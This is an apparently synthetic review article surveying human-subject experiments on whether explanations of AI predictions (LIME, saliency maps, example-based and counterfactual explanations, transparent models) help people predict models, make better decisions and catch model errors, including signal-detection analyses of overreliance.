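# Do Explanations of AI Predictions Help People Decide Better and Catch Errors? The Evidence from Human-Subject Experiments

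## How the experiments work

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs from so many numerical weights that nobody can work out the reasons by inspecting them. Researchers therefore add an explanation, which is information presented with the output that purports to show why the model gave it or why it is right. In theory, a doctor or loan officer who can see the grounds for a prediction can better tell whether it is sound or mistaken. Researchers have tested this idea in many controlled experiments on people, most of which are variations on one basic trial.

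Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran a typical experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* A participant opens a web page with a beer review on the left and two buttons on the right, "positive" and "negative". An on-screen assistant named Marvin appears over the button for the label a model has predicted, and a percentage under the button shows the model's confidence. Coloured highlights mark the words in the review that contributed most to that prediction. The participant reads the review, clicks a button, learns at once whether the answer was correct, and goes on to the next of 50 reviews. The model, a classifier that uses the 2019 language model RoBERTa, labels 42 of the 50 correctly. In a parallel set of book reviews, one of its mistakes was to label a mostly negative review "positive" with 62.7 per cent confidence. The experiment measures, among other things, whether participants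 catch such mistakes.

### Conditions, pay and the right comparison

Researchers create an experiment's conditions by removing parts of this display. In the simplest condition, people label the reviews alone. Other groups see the model's label, the label and its confidence, or the label, confidence and an explanation. AI-only advice means a label, with or without confidence, but no explanation. Bansal and colleagues compared people working alone, people who saw the label and confidence, and people who also saw one of several kinds of explanation. They did not include a group that saw only the label.

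Software assigns each participant to a condition at random, so that motivated or skilled people don't cluster in one group. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people per condition, and everyone who worked on a given set saw the same reviews in the same order. Putting each person through several conditions in turn costs less, but what people learn in one condition carries over to the next. Many experiments mix the two approaches. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of an AI fact-checker, each participant saw only one kind of explanation (or none) but saw both correct and incorrect verdicts, with high and low certainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which is closer to a fact-checker's real choice than having to answer "true" or "false".

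Most participants are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They can earn fastest by clicking without reading, so researchers usually pay for accuracy. Bansal and colleagues paid participants 50 cents for taking part and 5 cents for each review they labelled correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90 per cent or a dollar for accuracy above 95. The model was 84 per cent accurate, so nobody could reach the bonus by copying it. The researchers also required participants to label four of six practice reviews correctly, and excluded anyone whose median time per review was under two seconds.

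Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 crowd-work studies of AI-assisted decisions and found a bonus of any kind in only 52, most often for performance. A few schemes also penalise errors. One study paid five cents for a correct final prediction and deducted two for a wrong one. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few studies that deliberately varied pay had mixed results, but they measured different things. One found that rewards changed how far people followed wrong advice, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust, at least over the small range it tested. So it is hard to know how much of the behaviour in these experiments would carry over to jobs where mistakes have more serious consequences.

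The choice of comparison group matters even more. Suppose people label 80 per cent of reviews correctly alone and 88 per cent when they see the model's label and highlighted words. The improvement could come from the label, the highlights or both. Researchers can separate these effects only by including a group that sees the same labels without the highlights. If that group also reaches 88 per cent, the highlights added nothing to accuracy.

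The two comparisons give very different results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks using standardised mean differences (the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread of individual scores). People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 and people given only AI advice by 0.09. For the beer reviews, where accuracy with confidence-only advice had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, 0.09 would be less than half a point, or one extra correct label in roughly 220 reviews. Among the studies that Haag judged to have a low risk of bias, the advantage over AI-only advice was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

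In some studies the baseline shows only the AI's label, and in others it also shows the AI's confidence, so Haag had to treat the two as the same condition. Bansal and colleagues argue for showing confidence, since most models can produce a score that tracks their chance of error and such scores help people decide. If an explanation beats only a bare label, it may help only by showing that the model is unsure, which people could learn from a percentage with less reading. The percentage has to be accurate, though. RoBERTa's raw confidence scores matched its real error rate poorly, so the researchers corrected them statistically before showing them to anyone.

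### From LIME to rationales

The coloured words in the beer review are a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a table column) affected the prediction. Bansal and colleagues computed the scores with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME works with any classifier because it only requires running the model on new inputs, without access to its internals.

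In an invented example of the procedure, a model gives the review "Lovely colour, dull taste" a 0.40 probability of being positive, so it labels the review negative.

1. LIME perturbs the input. It makes many altered copies of the review by deleting words at random, and it records for each copy which words remain.
2. It runs the model on every copy. Say the output rises to 0.85 without "dull", falls to 0.10 without "lovely" and comes to 0.55 without either, while deleting "colour" or "taste" changes nothing.
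3. It weights each copy by closeness to the original. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where x is the original review, z the copy, D a measure of distance between them and σ a setting for how fast the weight drops off. A copy that lacks one word counts for more than a copy that lacks three.
4. It fits a simple linear model g, with one coefficient per word, to the recorded outputs f(z). The best coefficients are those that minimise the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. A cap K limits how many words may have a coefficient other than zero, because a reader cannot take in hundreds of them.
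5. It reads off the coefficients. Here "lovely" gets +0.30 and "dull" gets −0.45, on top of a constant of 0.55. The display then colours "dull", the word that did most to produce the label "negative".

Real models are rarely this simple. The coefficients describe how the model behaves near this one review, and a word that matters here may not matter in another. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what drove the prediction. If the effect of one word depends strongly on another even near this review, as it might in "not bad", then no set of separate word scores can be fully faithful. The explanation is also limited by the parts it scores. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches could never explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole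 image.

A feature attribution for an image is usually a saliency map, a heatmap over the picture in which the brightest areas influenced the prediction most. Many methods compute these maps from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Lai, Chen and colleagues suggest in their 2021 survey of the experiments, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, that people may find saliency maps noisier and more confusing than highlighted words in a text.

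Example-based explanations show the user the training cases most similar to the one being predicted, along with their true outcomes. The system commonly measures similarity by distance in the model's internal representation. For a predicted house price, the system might show similar houses and their actual prices, and the user judges whether the comparison is fair.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. A common example is a rejected loan application that the model would have approved if the applicant's income had been $10,000 higher. The user learns which side of the model's cutoff the case fell on and how close it was.

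Rationales are explanations in ordinary sentences that argue for an answer. Bansal and colleagues used them for a third task, logic questions from the American law-school admission test, because coloured words cannot show a contradiction between two statements. In 2021 they found no automated method that wrote usable rationales, so one of the researchers condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong options. The sentences beside the model's answer therefore argued for whichever option it had picked and contained no information about the model itself. Many other experiments also use explanations, and even predictions, that the researchers made up by hand. This gives tight control over what participants see and can show how people respond to a plausible argument, but it leaves open whether explanations from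 a real method would have the same effect.

No type of explanation clearly leads to higher average accuracy than the others. Haag found a difference from AI-only advice of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between the types could easily be due to chance.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

Once a participant has seen the model's answer and given a final answer, the trial falls into one of four cells. The table follows the layout in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), which labels the two kinds of error "overtrust" and "undertrust".

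| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Appropriate acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. When there are only two possible labels, a person's final accuracy equals the share of cases in which they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one, because rejecting a wrong label means choosing the correct one. With more options, accuracy can be lower than that share, because someone can reject the model's wrong answer to a law-school question and still pick another wrong option.

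Accuracy alone does not show which of the mistakes in the table a participant makes. In the beer review task, the model labels 42 of the 50 reviews correctly and 8 wrongly. A participant who accepts every label scores 84 per cent, with complete overreliance and no underreliance. Another participant who rejects four of the wrong labels and four of the right ones also scores 84 per cent. An explanation that changed the first participant's decisions into the second's would leave accuracy the same but halve the number of model errors accepted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

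The cells record agreement with the model, but people can agree with it without being influenced by it. A participant who would have misread the review anyway is still counted in the overreliance cell. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they reveal the model's, and count how often people switch. This takes longer and changes the task, because people who have already committed to an answer think about the case differently from people who see the advice first.

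### Outcomes and levels of evaluation

Experiments that claim to test whether explanations "work" often measure different things. Some ask participants to predict the model's behavior. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Success at these tasks is called simulatability. A person can do them well without knowing whether the model is right.

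Error detection means rejecting the model's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones. A participant who rejects every answer hasn't shown any ability to tell the two apart. Final accuracy is the share of decisions that participants get right after seeing the model's advice. Some researchers use a stricter standard, complementary performance, which requires the person and model together to do better than either alone. To find flaws, participants look over many predictions and judge whether the model as a whole depends on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use of explanations in their experiments with LIME.

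The last measure is self-reported trust, along with ratings of how helpful or understandable an explanation seemed. These ratings are easy to collect but also easy to misread. In the beer experiment, 70 per cent of participants who saw hand-picked highlights that adapted to the model's confidence rated the AI's help as useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw confidence alone. But Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Lai and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People may follow advice they distrust because they are short of time or unsure of themselves, and they may report that they understand a model whose behaviour they cannot describe.

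Studies also differ in how close they come to the situation in which someone would use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task, or a close part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses. They recommend comparing the model's explanations with explanations that people wrote for the same purpose.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. Forward simulation belongs here, as does asking which of two explanations is better.
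- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score the explanation by some formal stand-in for quality, for instance how few features it uses.

Tests without people are fast and cheap, but their results bear on human understanding only if earlier experiments have linked it to the formal measure they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend matching the claim to the evaluation. An experiment in which crowd workers label beer reviews can support a claim about how people in general respond to highlighted words, but a claim about radiologists should be tested on radiologists. Lai and colleagues found that experiments seldom used experts as participants, even for tasks that call for expertise, such as medical diagnosis or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

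Most research on AI explanations doesn't test them with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent. That figure is surely too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not for "user study", a very common name for such a test. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found a share of one in five. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no.

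## Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Researchers test this with two tasks from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and its output. In some tests they then edit the input to change the output, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, and in others they predict the output after a given edit.

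Forward simulation is flawed if people see the explanation for the input they are tested on, because many explanations contain the answer. LIME's display, for example, can include the model's predicted probability, which a participant can copy without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four safeguards against this and related problems. They explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They compared the results with how people did after studying the same examples without explanations. They required a prediction for every test item, because a method that explains only a few inputs well looks better if people can skip the rest. They also chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, because people can otherwise score well by doing the task themselves. If a classifier labels 80 per cent of film reviews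 correctly, a careful reader who ignores it will still match it about 80 per cent of the time.

These precautions do not rule out every shortcut. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of human participants and balanced the test items in the same way. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70 per cent of a classifier's outputs from the task description and category names alone. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50 per cent, so the language models must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. The researchers then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", but a dummy explanation that only revealed the category's real name outscored every genuine method. People could also guess from the category names, or use an explanation to work out the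 names when they are hidden.

### Small models and tables of data

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people the model itself instead of using an explanation method. They analysed the answers of 930 online participants, who each worked through three models by hand, using worksheets that set out the arithmetic. One model was a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Another was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. The third was a neural network with a single hidden layer of three nodes. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output, without giving participants space to redo the calculation.

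Participants got the original output right 77 per cent of the time for the tree, 64 per cent for the regression and 60 per cent for the network, where guessing would give 50. After the change, the figures were 77, 62 and 54 per cent, and the network result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some people spent more than half an hour on the network. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets for the regression and the network. But everyone had a complete and accurate description of a tiny network, so a misleading explanation can't be why they failed.

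Larger networks have far too many weights for a worksheet, and people need some kind of summary. Hase and Bansal compared five:

- LIME, with the five features it scored highest.
- Anchor, which finds a rule of the form "as long as this word is present, the prediction will almost always stay the same".
- Prototype, a model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored cases and shows the closest one.
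- Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two neural classifiers. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the classifier's outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the classifier's output for an edited input before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

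Without explanations, people correctly predicted 63 per cent of the model's outputs for the reviews and 71 per cent for the census records. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the records but only 1.0 on the reviews. Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual tests and lowered it slightly on the forward tests. No other method made a statistically reliable difference; Composite, for example, raised accuracy on the records by 0.3 points. With margins of error of about 8 to 13 points, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It could also have shown a false benefit, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such estimates from the same answers, about one of which would look significant by chance, and because the explanations always came in the second round, after people had practised.

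One of the film reviews shows how explanations could fail. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the label changed to negative. After seeing an explanation, people gave the right answer only 7 times out of 13. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive label nearly certain, but the rule did not apply once that word was removed. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, including the three that changed, so its display did not suggest that the edits would matter. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is enough to produce a prediction from what the prediction depends on.

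### Heatmaps

Results for images are just as mixed. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but never for the photograph they were judging. Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, against 55.1 per cent for those who did not. The difference amounts to less than one extra photograph in 14 and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

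The classifier's mistakes were harder to predict than its successes. Across all groups, people were right about 79.4 per cent of the photographs in which the classifier correctly found the animal, but only 46.9 per cent of those in which it found an animal that was not there and 36.7 per cent of those in which it missed one. Even people with maps were right less than 50 per cent of the time on both kinds of mistake. Alqaraawi and colleagues treat this breakdown as tentative because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the classifier correctly found no animal.

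The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the classifier responded to, participants with maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs. These made up 84 per cent of the features they mentioned, against 55 per cent for participants without maps. But people can know that legs matter without knowing how much they matter, or whether the classifier will detect them in a new pose. A heatmap also can't highlight the lighting or contrast of a whole picture, and when the classifier misses an animal there is often little to highlight.

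Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, looked only at mistakes. They told crowd workers that an algorithm had mislabelled a picture and asked which of five labels it had given. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the picture, made with three methods. In the better controlled of two experiments, which showed the same 200 pictures to two separate groups, the heatmaps lowered accuracy from 73 to 63 per cent. In the other, accuracy fell from 81 to 73 per cent.

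Most of the drop in people's accuracy came from two kinds of classifier mistake. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, accuracy fell from 84 per cent without heatmaps to 66 per cent with them. When it had inferred an object from the surroundings, such as a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none, accuracy fell from 59 to 41 per cent. The lookalike cases were probably easy without heatmaps, because Shen and Huang drew the four false options at random from about 1,000 labels, so often only one option resembled the picture. Heatmaps may have distracted people from that resemblance. When the classifier had used only part of an object, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps, but the difference could be due to chance.

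Heatmaps can help a great deal when the model follows a rule that people can grasp. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of computing them on 1,150 crowd workers. Each participant trained on five images with the model's outputs, predicted its output for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Heatmaps appeared only during training. The researchers scored each method as

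Utility = P(prediction matches the model, after training with heatmaps) / P(prediction matches the model, after training without them)

so that a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. They combined the scores from the three rounds.

The first model distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants who trained with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, scored 1.34. By the last round they correctly predicted 84 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 63 per cent for people who had trained without heatmaps. On the second task, which involved two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart, the best methods scored 1.13. No method beat the baseline for the third model, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

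Colin and colleagues tested whether more faithful heatmaps were more useful. A standard test of faithfulness deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Methods that did well on this test did not help people more, and if anything helped them less. The researchers propose instead that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model used, but not which feature of that part mattered. Knowing that the model used the snow is enough for the huskies, but knowing that it used the ears is not much help with two species of fox, because the model could be responding to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful the more the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The idea would also fit Shen and Huang's result for lookalike objects, but it rests on three tasks, and in only one of them did every method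 fail to help.

### How people reason from attributions

None of these experiments recorded how participants got from the explanation to their prediction. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted the output of classifiers with only five input attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Some students saw attributions as coloured bars that pointed towards one label or the other. They all used roughly the same method, adding up the bars and choosing the side with more. Other students saw bars that showed importance but not direction, and interpreted them in several ways. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, regardless of how much of either the wine contained.

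The researchers then tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. Participants trained on ten cases in each of two sessions and predicted the model's outputs for new cases, with and without the bars in view. The table gives the percentage of outputs they predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Never saw explanations | Trained with directional bars, bars hidden in test | Trained with directional bars, bars visible in test |
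|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68 | 80 | 86 |
| Wine quality | 61 | 67 | 84 |
| Forest cover | 58 | 57 | 95 |

When people could see the bars, they could often add them up to work out the prediction, which Hase and Bansal designed their test to prevent. Much of the advantage disappeared once the bars were hidden. Rawshan and colleagues describe a lasting benefit from training with explanations, but of their six comparisons with the no-explanation group, only the one for importance bars on the wine data was statistically significant (69 per cent against 61).

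To infer how the online participants had reasoned, the researchers built a computer model of each strategy they had heard from the students. The model stores past cases and gives each a weight of exp(−αd + A) when a new case arrives. Here d is the distance between the stored case and the new one, α is how sharply the person distinguishes similar cases, and A is a memory term that shrinks over time. They then looked for the strategy that best matched each person's answers. Depending on the dataset, between 32 and 65 per cent of those trained on directional bars still seemed to be adding up attributions from memory when the bars were absent. The others had gone back to comparing a few attributes with earlier cases. About 14 per cent of all participants were best described as guessing.

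*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same team, compared two ways to explain a model's overall behaviour, a fixed weight for each attribute and a decision tree. The 340 participants did better with weights on wine data, where the effects of the attributes roughly add up, and better with the tree on mushroom data, where they do not. They found the tree harder to apply from memory. They also did worse when they had to change an attribute to flip the model's prediction than when they only had to say what the model would predict, because flipping it required reasoning backwards from the result.

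Language models' explanations of their own answers have done better in at least one counterfactual test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to variations on 50 questions. Participants predicted more accurately when they could read GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question.

### Predicting the model and deciding well

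People using a model to make a decision can already see its output, so they need to judge whether it is right rather than predict it. Being able to predict the model could still help, because someone who has learned that a classifier takes snow as a sign of wolves will doubt its label for a dog in the snow. Rawshan and colleagues also see understanding a model's predictions as a prerequisite for working well with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) likewise treats forward simulation as a minimal requirement, but warns that success at it may not improve how well the person and model perform together.

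People can catch a model's error without being able to predict what the model will do. For example, a reader can see that a beer review is negative without knowing why a classifier labelled it positive. Being able to predict a model is also not enough to catch its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's output best when they could see how it worked, but seeing this could also make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

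*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly tested the link between predicting an AI's decisions and making decisions with its advice, using the same materials for both. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what an AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The researchers had scripted the AI to be wrong on six plates. Half of its explanations showed four similar plates, and the other half listed the ingredients it had recognised.

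| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy of own decision, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of own decision, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted this AI more, after predicting it | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted this AI more, after deciding with it | 35% | 65% |

A designer who ran only the prediction task would have found the two kinds of explanation equally effective. In the decision task, people rejected many more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw similar plates than when they saw the other kind of explanation. Explanations of either kind also raised overall accuracy from 68 per cent with AI-only advice to 74 per cent.

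Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but they can make a decision by simply accepting the AI's advice. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention. Most preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Each participant in the main decision experiment saw only three wrong AI answers per kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Because the experiments compared only two kinds of explanation, they can show that a prediction task sometimes misleads, but not how often.

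Ratings did not identify the helpful explanations either. The people making decisions trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though they accepted more of its mistakes. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The Composite was among the highest rated but barely helped. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so ratings and accuracy could still be modestly related.

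For some purposes, though, people need only to predict the model, and it matters little whether simulatability also improves decisions made with the model's advice. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learning model. The lawyer may want to check that the score follows from the model, and to argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different. An auditor may need to predict how a model will treat kinds of applicants it has not yet processed.

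How to test it depends on what the person will have in front of them. A lawyer with the full formula can work through it, as Slack and colleagues' participants did. An auditor who has seen explanations for a sample of cases has to generalise to others. For the auditor's task, the 57 per cent that people scored on forest cover without the bars in view is more informative than the 95 per cent they scored with them.

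## Noticing that a particular answer is wrong

A person checking a model's answers must decide from imperfect evidence which to reject. A radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft or noise faces the same kind of problem, and psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying the theory to people who oversee AI. Signal detection theory measures separately how well someone can tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily that person rejects answers of either kind, whereas accuracy combines the two.

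### Sensitivity and the threshold for rejecting

The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of the model's wrong answers that a person rejects. The false-alarm rate F is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Two formulas turn them into a sensitivity, d′, and a threshold, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that every answer gives the person some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for wrong answers but varies from case to case. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong answers. The threshold is how strong the impression must be before the person rejects the answer. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers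 equally often has a d′ of zero, however many errors they catch.

In an invented example with only two possible labels, explanations make people more willing to accept the model's answers, including its wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 70% |
| Errors caught (H) | 40% | 30% |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 15% | 10% |
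| Sensitivity d′ | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Threshold c | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 76% | 78% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 60% |

With the better model, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76 without explanations and 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 with them. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would report a benefit, although people caught a quarter fewer errors and were no better at telling which answers were wrong. The same behaviour lowers accuracy when the model is right in fewer than two thirds of cases, such as when it is right only half the time.

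The best threshold depends on how often the model errs and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [stake on a right answer / stake on a wrong answer]

The stake on an answer is the gain from judging it correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, plus the loss from misjudging it. A person should reject an answer when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, β* is 4 when the stakes on right and wrong answers are equal. If the stake on a wrong answer is four times that on a right one, β* falls to 1, and the person should reject far more often.

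If only accuracy matters, both groups in the example reject answers too readily by this standard, since accepting every answer would give 80 per cent accuracy. Even with the ideal threshold, a person with a d′ of 0.78 would reach only about 80.5 per cent, so a larger gain would require better sensitivity.

Measuring sensitivity (d′) requires many model errors, but most experiments show each participant only a few. Someone who catches three errors out of three has a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which changes the hit rate to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

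Researchers also disagree about what to call a hit. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the word for following correct advice, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ the same. They reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.4. Four of the datasets, including the beer reviews, also had a total of 16 groups that saw explanations. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of better discrimination or greater willingness to take advice in these groups.

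A display can shift the threshold without visibly affecting accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The threshold for answering "yes" was 0.19 lower among people who saw an AI recommendation than among those who had no AI. It was 0.34 lower than the no-AI group among people who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Because people were judging whether a theme was present, not whether the AI was wrong, the lower threshold means they accepted more false themes and does not directly measure overreliance.

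### Transparent models and overpriced apartments

The largest set of experiments on catching a model's errors tested whether people do it better when they can see how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 online workers, across four experiments, to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants had help from a linear regression, which in its simplest version was:

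price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight features of the apartment. It was either "clear," with these numbers on display, or a "black box" that gave only the price. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment, so any difference in estimates among the four groups with a model had to come from the presentation.

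Participants practised on ten apartments whose real prices they learned afterwards. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The researchers chose the last two apartments to exploit the high value the model placed on bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, 83 per cent too high. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

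As expected, people were best at predicting the output of the clear model with two features. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than they followed the black box with eight features. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because its prices were more accurate than their adjusted ones.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). The difference was modest, roughly $40,000 based on the published test statistics. The evidence is weaker for the apartment with two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's price, although in an analysis they had not planned, the researchers found that people made larger errors with clear models. People with no model estimated that apartment's price better than people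 with one.

People with clear models followed the model more closely when it was badly wrong, but slightly less closely on the ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. A general increase in compliance therefore cannot explain the result. It looks like a loss of sensitivity, unlike the shift in threshold in the invented example.

In the second experiment, the researchers divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results from 750 new participants were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before learning there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The clear models did no detectable harm in this experiment.

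Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is information overload. People busy reading the model's numbers may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, they had already examined each apartment without that distraction. The second is anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People with a black box tended to guess too low for the odd apartments, as if they expected the model to allow for the strange layout, and the low guess may have pulled their estimates down. People who could see the formula guessed the model's high price correctly, which may have pulled their estimates up.

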